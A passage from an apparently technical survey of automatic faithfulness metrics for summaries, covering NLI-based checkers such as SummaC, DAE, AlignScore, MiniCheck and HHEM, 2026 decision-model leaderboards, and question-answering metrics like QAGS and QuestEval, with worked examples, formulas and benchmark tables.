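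A maximum depends on a single score, and even a good NLI model sometimes gets a pair badly wrong. The second version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses every score in a column. It sorts the scores into equal-width bins and counts the scores in each. With five bins, the first column of the matrix becomes 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores lie below 0.2, one lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and one lies above 0.8. The third column becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. A small trained layer scores the sentence with a weighted sum of these counts, and the summary's score is again the average of its sentence scores. The published version has 50 bins. Because it has so few weights to learn, 10,000 of FactCC's synthetic examples were enough to train it, and it reached 74.4%.

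Low scores are harder to trace to a particular pair of sentences with SummaC-Conv than with SummaC-ZS, and SummaC-Conv needs a new threshold for each kind of text. *MiniCheck* tested both versions on ten newer datasets. With a threshold tuned for each dataset, SummaC-Conv was slightly ahead, at 71.3% against 70.4%. With one threshold fixed at the middle of the scale, SummaC-Conv fell to 62.1%, while SummaC-ZS fell only to 67.9%.

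### How finely to cut the text

Laban and colleagues also varied the size of the pieces. These are the balanced accuracies of SummaC-ZS with two NLI models:

| Article cut into | Summary cut into | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| not cut | not cut | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| not cut | sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| paragraphs | sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| pairs of sentences | sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
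| sentences | sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| sentences | not cut | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both the article and the summary into sentences adds 14 points for the model trained only on MNLI and nothing for the model also trained on VitaminC. The second model does best when it compares each summary sentence with the whole article. Splitting only the article works badly for both models, since one article sentence rarely supports a whole summary. SummaC-Conv did best with pairs of article sentences, at 74.7%, but single sentences were 0.3 points behind.

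Length is mainly a problem for models trained on short premises. In *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020), an MNLI model ranked single pairs of sentences reasonably well but could not rank whole summaries against whole articles, and results improved steadily as the training premises got longer. A developer can either shorten the article to suit the model or train the model on longer text.

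### What the best single sentence misses

SummaC-ZS assumes that one article sentence is enough to support each summary sentence. The Leal summary is fully faithful, but it draws on both sentences of the museum article and neither entails it alone, so even a perfect NLI model would give it a low score. The uninformative Monday summary would score close to 1 because the article's first sentence entails all of it.

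References between sentences can lead a checker to reject true claims or accept false ones. "Tomás Leal will lead the roof repairs" is true to the museum article, but the article's second sentence says only that he will lead "the work", and a reader needs the first sentence to know what the work is. A false claim can pass, as with FactCC, when a pronoun refers to one person in the summary and another in the article.

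Pairs of article sentences solve the problem only when the two sentences are neighbours, as in the museum article. InFusE, the method in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* (2024), can combine sentences from anywhere in the article. For each summary sentence, it ranks the article sentences by their entailment scores, starts with the best one as the premise, and adds the others in order, one at a time. Because the ranking scores each article sentence alone, a sentence that matters only in combination with another may rank low.

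### Checking one grammatical link at a time

A sentence can also be too large a unit to check. The Reis summary has one wrong name, and a single score for the sentence doesn't show where the error is. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, check each grammatical link between words separately. The link-by-link classifier that did best on XSum in their 2021 study is based on this method, dependency arc entailment (DAE).

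A dependency parser, a program that analyses grammar, turns a sentence into arcs. Each arc joins a word to another word that depends on it and has a label for the relation. In the Reis summary, one arc joins "led" to "Reis" and marks her as the person who leads. An arc is classed as entailed if the source supports its relation, and as not entailed otherwise.

Labelling arcs by hand is slow and needs annotators who understand grammar, so Goyal and Durrett derived the labels from paraphrases. A model generated ten paraphrases of each sentence and ranked them by probability. They labelled an arc as entailed if it appeared in the original sentence or in a trusted paraphrase. They assumed that the least probable paraphrases contain most of the errors, so they labelled new arcs in the bottom three as not entailed. If the top paraphrase also contained one of these arcs, they left it unlabelled.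 The automatic labels matched their hand labels 82% of the time on 100 sentence pairs.

The classifier scores every arc, and the sentence's score is the average. The minimum would fit the definition better, since a single unsupported arc makes a sentence unfaithful, but it proved very unstable. With averaging, a sentence with eleven supported arcs and one rejected arc can still score 0.92.

Goyal and Durrett tested DAE on the 373 sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues' study, where FactCC had preferred the correct sentence 70.0% of the time. DAE preferred it 83.6% of the time, and people 83.9%. An NLI model built on the same language model scored 82.0%, so DAE's advantage over ordinary entailment is small here. The advantage was larger when both kinds of model were trained on the same amount of MNLI data, with the arc-level model scoring 78.5% and the sentence-level model 68.8%. In a similar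 test on paraphrases, DAE and the NLI model tied at 79.0%.

DAE is better at catching invented text and swapped subjects and objects than at accepting synonyms. Arcs don't mark negation or words such as "all" and "some", so the classifier must detect these from the rest of the sentence. DAE also doesn't penalize omissions. If the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging", the output "In the morning" gets a high score. The other checkers in this section have the same limitation because they all start from what the output states.

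### AlignScore, MiniCheck and HHEM

Later developers mostly returned to larger units and put their effort into training data. *MiniCheck* compared several generations of checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of documents and claims with human labels, which then combined ten datasets of news summaries, meeting summaries, answers to questions and other text. Every checker used one fixed threshold:

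| Checker | What it compares | Training examples | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | grammatical links with the source | 95,000 | 110 million | 64.9% |
| SummaC-ZS | claim with single sentences | 371,000 | 60 million | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | claim with chunks of the document | 4.7 million | 355 million | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | claim with the document | 35,000 | 770 million | 74.7% |
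| GPT-4, prompted | claim with the document | not public | not public | 75.3% |

AlignScore (2023) splits the article into chunks, as SummaC does, but its chunks are longer. Its developers trained it on several tasks that involve matching the meaning of two texts, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). It gained 2.3 points when the MiniCheck team trained it further on 14,000 synthetic examples.

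About half of those examples start from a claim, for which GPT-4 writes supporting and unsupporting documents. The other half start from a real document, which the program cuts into three parts. GPT-4 summarises each part in one sentence. The program then deletes that part's sentences one at a time and checks after each deletion whether the remaining text still supports the summary sentence. It also pairs the summary sentence with the other two parts, which may repeat the same information in different words. These steps teach the checker to combine evidence from several sentences, which SummaC-ZS cannot do.

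Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the synthetic examples themselves, and the automatic labels matched their agreed verdicts about four times in five. Training on the synthetic examples still improved the largest MiniCheck model, which scored 59.9% after training on 21,000 NLI examples alone and 74.7% with the 14,000 synthetic ones added. Running it on the benchmark's 13,000 test claims cost $0.24, against $107 for GPT-4. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found it nearly as accurate as GPT-4o (83.1% against 84.3%) on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies.

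In *MiniCheck*'s tests, splitting each claim into single facts and passing the claim only if every fact passed raised AlignScore by 1.1 points and SummaC-ZS by 1.2, but it lowered the largest MiniCheck model by 1.4 and required two to four times as many checks. The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that pronouns and other references were clear without the surrounding text. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, and improved none of the checkers. They think the models often guess correctly what a pronoun refers to, but they expect rewriting to matter more as answers get longer and more complex.

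HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, comes from Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering systems. Vectara uses it to rank language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content. The company keeps the training details confidential, except that the data for the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, include human-labelled examples from a dataset called RAGTruth. Version 2.0 added support for longer documents and for languages other than English. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, compared HHEM with other checkers on four sets of summaries. They ran each checker on whole summaries and on single claims that a language model had extracted from them. These are the average balanced accuracies:

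| Checker | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| AlignScore (large) | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa version) | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 61.7% | 62.5% |

AlignScore and the smaller MiniCheck score six or seven points higher when they check a summary claim by claim, while Bespoke-MiniCheck does better on whole summaries. HHEM is the smallest model in the table and does well for its size. The comparison may understate its performance, because one of the four datasets, FaithBench, consists of articles on which HHEM, TrueTeacher and other detectors had disagreed, which makes it unusually hard for HHEM and TrueTeacher.

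Bespoke-MiniCheck, made by the company Bespoke Labs, is a larger successor to MiniCheck. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the checker's training examples came from Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, and the checker led the leaderboard when it appeared, ahead of much bigger models. The company's method for selecting the examples is proprietary.

### The leading checkers in late 2026

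Some recent work adapts trained checkers to a field or makes their verdicts easier to follow. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic claims about financial documents. Accuracy rose by 15 points on its own synthetic data, from 71.7% to 86.7%, but by only 6.4 and 4.0 points on two outside datasets. Synthetic training data again helped most on text made in the same way. *InFi-Check* (2026) builds 15,660 training examples that pair each sentence of a claim with the source sentences supporting it, so that a checker can learn to classify errors in more detail. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact model to write a short chain of reasoning before it answers yes or no.

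Decision models, which companies began to release in 2026, now top the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the standings on 15 November 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with an average balanced accuracy of 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0%, Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev at 78.7%, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra at 78.5%. The average now covers eleven datasets because the maintainers added RAGTruth.

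On the ten datasets that *MiniCheck* used, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, 3.7 points higher than the largest MiniCheck model of 2024. Two fifths of that gain comes from WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims and their cited sources, where the score rose from 72.2% to 87.1%. On ExpertQA, which covers answers to experts' questions, it rose only from 59.0% to 60.4%. On the summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, nimble-v4-max scores 67.6%, below MiniCheck's 69.9%. That test set has only 57 unsupported claims, so the difference could be noise, but the result gives no reason to prefer the newer and much larger model for checking news summaries.

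Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which their company sells, does better on those summaries. It splits a claim into parts, puts questions about each part to two decision models and usually a general language model, and counts a contradiction only when two of the three agree. Its overall average is 79.51%, with a 95% interval from 78.47% to 80.53%, so it is level with the leader. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries it scored 76.45% and caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, against 21 for one of its decision models alone. It was right on 15 claims that this model got wrong, and AI agents that reviewed the errors attributed eight of these to reading the summary one sentence at a time. This is a small sample and the vendor's own analysis, but it suggests that splitting a summary into sentences, as SummaC does, can still help models that read a whole article at once. On WiCE the stricter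 procedure hurt performance, as GauntletScore rejected fair paraphrases and scored 81.9%, below all the leading models.

The same decision model did worse on long documents, scoring 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on documents of 800 words or more. Part of that gap may come from the different mix of datasets at each length.

Decision models also tend to pass too many unsupported claims. Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, gave 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI. Their balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, well within the margin of error, but Jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra passed 14.1%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims and Astra cost $8.93. A user who chose Jev because the accuracies were similar would save almost all of that money but let through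 about nine more of every hundred unsupported claims.

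## QuestEval: scoring a summary by asking questions

The entailment checkers do not lower a summary's score for leaving out the article's main point. Metrics based on question answering can test both faithfulness and informativeness. A reader should get the same answer to a question from a faithful summary as from the article. An informative summary should also let the reader answer the important questions about the article without seeing it. In an automatic version, one model usually writes the questions and another answers them.

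### SummaQA, QAGS and FEQA

SummaQA, introduced by Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, draws its questions from the source. It hides a name in an article sentence, which would turn part of the museum article into "The architect ____ will lead the work". A question-answering model then reads only the summary and tries to fill the gap. One score is the word overlap between the model's answer and the hidden name, and the other is the probability that the model gives to the hidden name. Both are averaged over the questions. An earlier metric, APES, hid names in a reference summary instead, so it could score only articles that came with one.

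People had rated the relevance of three systems' summaries of 100 articles. SummaQA's probability score had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with those ratings, compared with 0.20 for its overlap score and 0.18 for ROUGE. The researchers also trained a summariser to maximise a weighted sum of the two SummaQA scores and ROUGE-L. Raters gave its summaries 6.21 out of 10 for relevance, up from 5.82, while readability hardly changed, going from 7.07 to 6.96. Training the same summariser to maximise ROUGE-L alone lowered relevance to 5.48 and readability to 2.14.

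QAGS and FEQA draw their questions from the summary. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) describes QAGS, in which a model writes questions about the names and noun phrases in a summary, and a program keeps 20 of them. A second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the average word overlap between the paired answers. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) works in nearly the same way, but it takes the phrase in the summary as the expected answer, so the answering model reads only the article.

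The word overlap is an F1 score: twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two answers. These are some of Wang and colleagues' published questions and answers, with the overlap calculated by this formula, ignoring "a":

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
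| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0 |
| Where were the birds found? | six separate catacombs | ancient Egypt | 0 |

The fourth row is a real error and scores 0, as it should. The second row names the wrong man but still gets half credit because the surnames match. In the last row, which comes from a different article, both answers are right but have no word in common.

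On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 54.5 with human judgements of faithfulness, while the best word-overlap metric reached 29.7. Papers on these metrics usually multiply correlations by 100, so 54.5 means 0.545. On 239 XSum summaries, QAGS reached only 17.5, against 13.2 for ROUGE-1. Durmus and colleagues tested FEQA on summary sentences they had annotated themselves and got 32.0 on CNN/DailyMail and 26.3 on XSum. The two teams used different summaries and labels, so these figures don't show which metric is better. Pagnoni and colleagues' FRANK annotations later made a direct comparison possible.

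Much of the trouble on XSum came from the question-answering model. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand and found that 32.5% of the answers from the article were wrong, against 1.75% of the answers from the summary. A news article is harder to search than a one-sentence summary. In a similar check of 100 FEQA questions, 94% were sound, but the answering model behaved correctly on only 78%. Wang and colleagues also expected summaries that copy whole sentences to get nearly perfect QAGS scores whether or not those sentences matter, and they recommended using QAGS alongside other metrics.

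### How QuestEval computes its score

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, put the two directions together. QuestEval needs only an article and a summary. It runs the following steps on both texts:

1. A program picks out the names and nouns in the text. Each one is a possible answer.
2. A question generator, a small version of Google's language model T5, receives the text and one of these answers and writes a question to fit.
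3. A second T5 model answers the question from the same text. If it doesn't return the original answer, the program discards the question.
4. The second model answers the remaining questions from the other text. It can also reply that the text contains no answer.

Step 3 removes badly formed questions. Suppose the generator receives the museum article and the answer "Monday", and writes "When will the museum close?" The answering model would return "May" instead of "Monday", so this step would remove the question. It would keep "When will the museum reopen?", written for the answer "October".

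QuestEval trains both of its T5 models on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Crowd workers wrote some of the questions to look answerable from the passage when they are not. A summary, however, usually lacks an answer because it never mentions the subject. Scialom and colleagues therefore added training examples that pair a question with an unrelated passage and label it unanswerable. With these examples and equal weight on every question, QuestEval's average correlation with human ratings rose from 32.4 to 33.1 on one dataset and from 28.5 to 30.4 on another.

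Precision uses the questions drawn from the summary. Suppose $n$ of them survive step 3. For question $i$, let $r_i$ be the expected answer and $a_i$ the answer the model finds in the source:

$$\text{Prec}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_1(a_i,r_i)$$

This is essentially the FEQA score. Recall uses the questions drawn from the source. If $m$ of these survive, let $w_j$ be a weight for the importance of question $j$, and $u_j$ the probability the model gives to "unanswerable" when it reads the summary:

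$$\text{Rec}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,(1-u_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j}$$

The final QuestEval score is the F-score of the two, that is, their harmonic mean.

Scialom and colleagues deliberately use the expected answers $r_i$ in the formula for precision but not in the one for recall. If the source has "ACL" and the summary has "Association for Computational Linguistics", the word overlap is 0 although the summary covers the point. Recall therefore measures only whether the summary contains an answer. Precision does compare the words, because the researchers judged that missing a faithfulness error is worse than penalizing a summary unfairly.

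QuestEval's recall replaced SummaQA's probability of the correct answer with the probability that the summary contains any answer at all. As the QuestEval paper acknowledges, a summary with a wrong answer therefore still counts as covering the point. SummaQA's probability score was less prone to this error.

### A worked example

Take this new summary of the museum article: "The Lisbon museum will close in May for repairs led by Ana Reis." It gets the closing date right, names the wrong person as leader of the work, and omits the reopening. Suppose that three questions drawn from the summary survive the filter:

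| Question from the summary | Expected answer | Answer from the article | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the museum close? | May | May | 1 |
| What will close in May? | Lisbon museum | clock museum | 0.5 |
| Who will lead the repairs? | Ana Reis | Tomás Leal | 0 |

Precision is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. The second question scores only 0.5, although both answers refer to the same museum.

Suppose also that three questions drawn from the article survive, with these invented weights and probabilities:

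| Question from the article | Weight | Probability that the summary has an answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will lead the work? | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| When will the museum reopen? | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Where is the museum? | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.180 |

The products add up to 1.115 and the weights to 1.9, so recall is 0.587. The harmonic mean of 0.5 and 0.587 is 0.54.

Most of that recall comes from the first question, which the summary gets wrong. If QuestEval gave no credit for wrong answers, recall would be 0.14 and the final score 0.21. Replacing "Ana Reis" with "Tomás Leal" would raise precision to 0.83 and barely change recall, for a final score of 0.69. So the wrong name lowers the score only through precision.

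Scialom and colleagues give a similar example. An article describes a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover in front of tourists, and the generator produces the question "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?" The model answers "Buckingham Palace" when given a correct summary and "St James's Palace" when given a summary that puts the event there. When the summary gives no location, it replies that there is no answer. These answers show which summary is wrong and which is incomplete.

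The score separates them less clearly. Recall gives the St James's Palace summary credit for the question because the summary contains an answer, even though it is wrong. The error should appear in precision, when the expected answer to a question generated from that summary is "St James's Palace" and the answer found in the article is "Buckingham Palace". But both answers contain "Palace", so the overlap is 0.4 instead of 0.

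### Learning which questions matter

An article yields many questions, but a good summary answers only a few. SummaQA weights every question equally, so a summary earns as much credit for a trivial detail as for the main point. QuestEval uses a model called the weighter to estimate how likely each question is to be important.

The weighter's training data come from articles that already have human summaries. The question generator writes questions from each article, and the answering model tries to answer them from the human summary. If it finds an answer, the question gets the label "important". The weighter learns to predict that label from the question and the article, so it needs no human summary when it scores a new text. Nobody checks the labels by hand, and any answer counts, even a wrong one, so the weighter also learns from the answering model's mistakes.

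Importance here means what the editors of CNN and the Daily Mail tended to put in their summaries. Scialom and colleagues point out that the buyer and the seller in a contract would want different things from a summary of it, and suggest training other weighters for other purposes. Someone who applies the news weighter to medical reports or meeting notes is judging importance by news editors' priorities.

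To test the weighter, QuestEval counted a question as important if its weight was above 0.5, and as answered if the model estimated that the summary was more likely than not to contain an answer. It then correlated the share of each kind of question with human ratings of relevance. The correlation was 37.6 for important questions that were answered, −33.5 for important questions left unanswered, and −5.7 for unimportant questions that were answered. The weighter therefore separates the questions that human raters care about from the rest.

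The learned weights have a much smaller effect on the final score. Compared with equal weights, they raised the correlation with relevance from 37.5 to 39.2 and lowered the correlation with consistency from 43.7 to 42.0. The average correlation across the four qualities that people rated rose from 33.1 to 33.5, which is too small a difference to matter to most users.

### Agreement with people

The main test used the 1,600 CNN/DailyMail summaries in SummEval. According to *WIDAR* (2022), which tested a variant of ROUGE on the same data, each article has 11 reference summaries, and three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency is faithfulness to the article. The instructions reproduced in *SummEval* (2020) define relevance as how well a summary includes all the important content and nothing else, so raters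 could penalize padding as well as omissions.

These are instance-level Pearson correlations with the expert ratings. The last column is the average over all four qualities:

| Metric | References per article | Consistency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 11 | 18.1 | 35.6 | 22.2 |
| BERTScore | 11 | 20.3 | 31.9 | 23.1 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1 | 11.0 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 11.8 |
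| SummaQA | 0 | 8.3 | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| QAGS | 0 | 20.4 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| QuestEval | 0 | 42.0 | 39.2 | 33.5 |

BERTScore matches the words of two texts by their internal representations in a language model, so it can give credit for synonyms. Like ROUGE, it compares the summary with references.

QuestEval's lead is largest on consistency, where its correlation is more than twice that of ROUGE-1 with 11 references and almost four times that of ROUGE-1 with one. This is expected, since ROUGE never uses the article. On relevance, QuestEval is only 3.6 points ahead of ROUGE-1 with 11 references. But few datasets have more than one reference per article, and with one reference ROUGE-1's correlation is about half of QuestEval's. SummaQA and QAGS each do better on the quality their questions suit.

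QuestEval's correlations are still modest. A correlation of 42.0 means the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in the consistency ratings, so it is useful for comparing averages over many summaries but is weak evidence about any one of them.

The second test used the 239 XSum summaries from the QAGS study. QuestEval reached 29.0 for consistency, against 17.5 for QAGS, 13.2 for ROUGE-1 and 2.5 for BERTScore. This result deserves less weight because the sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval around 29.0 that runs from about 17 to 40. Scialom and colleagues also used this dataset to choose their settings, so that SummEval stayed unseen until the final test, and this tends to inflate scores slightly.

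The human labels are also not very reliable. XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the article, so a summary may contain a name that is missing from the article. This confused Wang and colleagues' annotators so much that the team put the opening sentence back before collecting labels. Agreement between annotators was still low, at 0.34 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

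Researchers still use SummEval to test new kinds of evaluator. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two language models' ratings of all 1,600 summaries with the experts' ratings. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, so its figures can't be compared directly with QuestEval's correlations.

### Two qualities in one number

Scialom and colleagues also tested precision and recall separately:

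| Version of QuestEval | SummEval consistency | SummEval relevance | SummEval average | XSum consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and recall, learned weights | 42.0 | 39.2 | 33.5 | 29.0 |
| Precision and recall, equal weights | 43.7 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 30.4 |
| Precision only | 46.5 | 22.2 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| Recall only | 30.5 | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.9 |

The QuestEval paper emphasizes the average, which rises by 18%, from 28.4 to 33.5, when recall is added to precision. This is a good argument for combining them if one wants a single number for overall quality. But precision alone tracks consistency better than the combined score does, by 4.5 points on SummEval and 3.7 on XSum, so leaving recall out gives a better measure of faithfulness. For relevance, the combined score is the best of the four, but recall alone is only 1.6 points behind.

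Like any F-score, the combined score also doesn't show which fault a summary has. Precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.4 gives 0.55, and so does the reverse. Durmus and colleagues had already argued in 2020 that content selection and faithfulness need separate measures. In their data, the ROUGE-1 score of an XSum sentence against its reference correlated at only 5.4 with human judgements of faithfulness.

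Some correlations in the table are higher than the formulas can explain. Recall gives credit for wrong answers, yet its correlation with consistency on SummEval is 30.5, higher than that of ROUGE-1 with 11 references. Precision alone has a correlation of 30.9 with fluency, which no part of QuestEval measures. This is probably because the 16 systems in SummEval differ a lot in strength, so the same summaries tend to be good or bad on several qualities at once, and a metric that measures one quality also correlates somewhat with the others. On the XSum summaries, which all come from one system, recall's correlation with consistency drops to 13.9.

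QuestEval's precision component alone is nearly the same method as QAGS, yet it scores 46.5 on SummEval and QAGS scores 20.4. Scialom and colleagues attribute the gap to implementation: they use a single filter for questions where QAGS uses several rules, and they trained their answering model on many plainly unanswerable questions. They report that each change helped and that the gains added up. The QAGS score on SummEval comes from their own reimplementation, but the comparison on XSum, 32.7 against 17.5, uses the QAGS result that Wang and colleagues published.

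Replacing a component sometimes has little effect. Wang and colleagues tried QAGS with question-answering models whose SQuAD scores ranged from 76 to 84, and its correlation with human judgments on CNN/DailyMail varied only between 51.4 and 55.2. The most accurate model gave the lowest correlation. Training both of QuestEval's models on questions about CNN articles instead of Wikipedia left its average correlation at 33.5. The number of questions has a clearer effect. QAGS's correlation on CNN/DailyMail was 41.6 with five questions per summary, 54.5 with 20 and 57.9 with 50.

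More questions also take more time. QuestEval keeps up to 20 wordings of each question, but Scialom and colleagues found that keeping just one lowers the average correlation by only 1.2 points and leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. Scoring one CNN/DailyMail summary took 2.53 seconds on a graphics card of the time, or 1.82 seconds when the questions generated from the article were already stored. Those questions need to be generated only once per article.

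### The released package

The released QuestEval package computes a slightly different score from the one in the paper. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, say that it compares two answers by averaging word overlap, BERTScore and answerability. The documentation for version 0.2.4 lists the same three components. *Data-QuestEval*, the version for tables, had replaced word overlap with BERTScore altogether.

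The average gives higher scores than the paper's formula to both paraphrases and errors. "Lisbon museum" and "clock museum" would probably score well above 0.5. In the worked example, the article answers the question "Who will lead the repairs?", so the question's answerability is close to 1. "Ana Reis" would therefore score about a third before BERTScore adds anything, where the paper's formula gives 0. Precision scores from the package are likely to be higher than the paper's formula would give, and the correlations in the tables above are for the paper's formula.

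The weighter also differs between the paper and the package. The package's documentation warns that the code has changed since the paper and that the weighter's input format is no longer correct, and it recommends an earlier version for anyone who needs the weighter. The package nevertheless turns the weighter on by default when a user sets the task to summarisation, though it leaves it off for the default task, a general comparison of two English texts.

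Users can also supply references, which changes the score. In the documentation's example, two outputs average 0.61 with sources and references and 0.55 with sources alone. The package produces a version string that records the models and score types, and a published QuestEval score is hard to reproduce without it.

When Kamoi and colleagues tested QuestEval as an error detector, they used only the questions drawn from the summary, because these track faithfulness better. They compared this version with QAFactEval, a later metric that also draws its questions only from the summary, and found a deeper problem in both. A question written from a summary with an error often contains that error.

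### Later uses

In *QFS-Composer*, Đuranović and Robnik Šikonja (2026) adapted QuestEval to Slovene, for which reference summaries are scarce. They trained new question and answer models and scored four language models' summaries of 21 news texts. They gave every question the same weight, replaced the probability of an answer with 1 or 0, and used at most ten questions in each direction.

The researchers adopted the first two changes after finding that these gave higher scores. However, higher scores don't show that a metric is better, and they had no human ratings to compare it with. Average scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.15, so most differences between systems were small compared with the variation between texts. The researchers attributed the low scores partly to valid paraphrases that fail the word comparison. The summaries also answered a user's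 query, so they deliberately left out parts of the article, which lowers QuestEval's recall.

*LongSumEval* (2026) keeps the two sets of questions but hands the work to large language models and reports two scores. Coverage is the share of important questions about the source that the summary can answer:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{n_a}{|Q_d|}$$

where $Q_d$ is the set of questions from the source and $n_a$ the number with an answer in the summary. For consistency, a model generates a set of questions $Q_s$ from the summary and compares each answer with the answer from the source. If the similarity $s_i$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$, the question scores 0:

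$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{|Q_s|}\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}(s_i>\tau)\,s_i$$

With a threshold of 0.6, the three answers in the museum example would give a consistency of 0.33 instead of 0.5, because "Lisbon museum" would no longer get half credit. Coverage would be 0.67, since the summary contains an answer to two of the three questions from the article, though one of those answers is the wrong name.

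## Where question-answering metrics go wrong, and whether they can point to the error

Kamoi and colleagues checked phrase by phrase whether question-answering metrics can locate the errors in a summary, and found that they mostly cannot. The metric did locate the error in the worked example, where the question "Who will lead the repairs?" scored 0 and the phrase it tested, "Ana Reis", was wrong. Each question tests one phrase, so a low score should mean that the phrase is wrong, which would make the metrics useful for correcting summaries as well as scoring them. Researchers were already using them to repair summaries before anyone had done this phrase-by-phrase check.

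### Testing the metrics phrase by phrase

The test needs summaries in which people have marked the incorrect words. Kamoi and colleagues used 300 summaries from CLIFF, 150 each for CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, and 46 from GD21, a set of XSum summaries that Goyal and Durrett annotated in 2021. Kamoi and colleagues counted a name or noun phrase as wrong if it contained any word marked as incorrect.

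They compared the precision half of QuestEval and the metric from *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) with two other methods, DAE and exact match. DAE is the classifier that checks grammatical links. Exact match flags every noun, number, adjective and pronoun in the summary that does not occur in the article.

The table gives F1 scores for finding wrong phrases, counting only phrases that both question-answering metrics scored. The last row is calculated from the share of wrong phrases in each full test set, so it is approximate.

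| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Flagging every phrase | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Exact match beat both QuestEval and QAFactEval at locating errors on all three datasets, although its lead over QAFactEval on GD21 was within the margin of error. QuestEval did only slightly better than flagging everything. But both metrics beat exact match and DAE at judging whole GD21 summaries, so a good summary-level score does not show that a metric can find the error.

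Exact match is not good at finding errors either. It would pass "Ana Reis" in the museum summary, because her name is in the article, and it flags any noun the summariser replaced with a synonym. It does well on XSum because many errors there are invented words. DAE was trained on human-labelled XSum summaries, which helps it on two of the three sets.

The human labels are noisy. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) cites a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.35 for CLIFF's word-by-word marks. When the team had 74 of CLIFF's summaries annotated again, they found seven that CLIFF had wrongly labelled fully supported. Noisy labels probably lower every method's score, but they don't obviously explain why looking words up works better than asking questions.

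### Inherited errors

Kamoi and colleagues trace much of the failure to the questions. One summary has its speaker collecting matchbox labels "for the past 15 years". The article supports the matchbox labels but not the 15 years. The metric then goes wrong in these steps:

1. A program selects "matchbox labels" as a phrase to check.
2. The question generator sees only the summary and writes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?"
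3. The filter keeps the question, because the summary contains the answer.
4. The answering model searches the article, finds nothing that anyone collected for 15 years, and returns "unanswerable".
5. "Matchbox labels" gets a low score, although it is correct.

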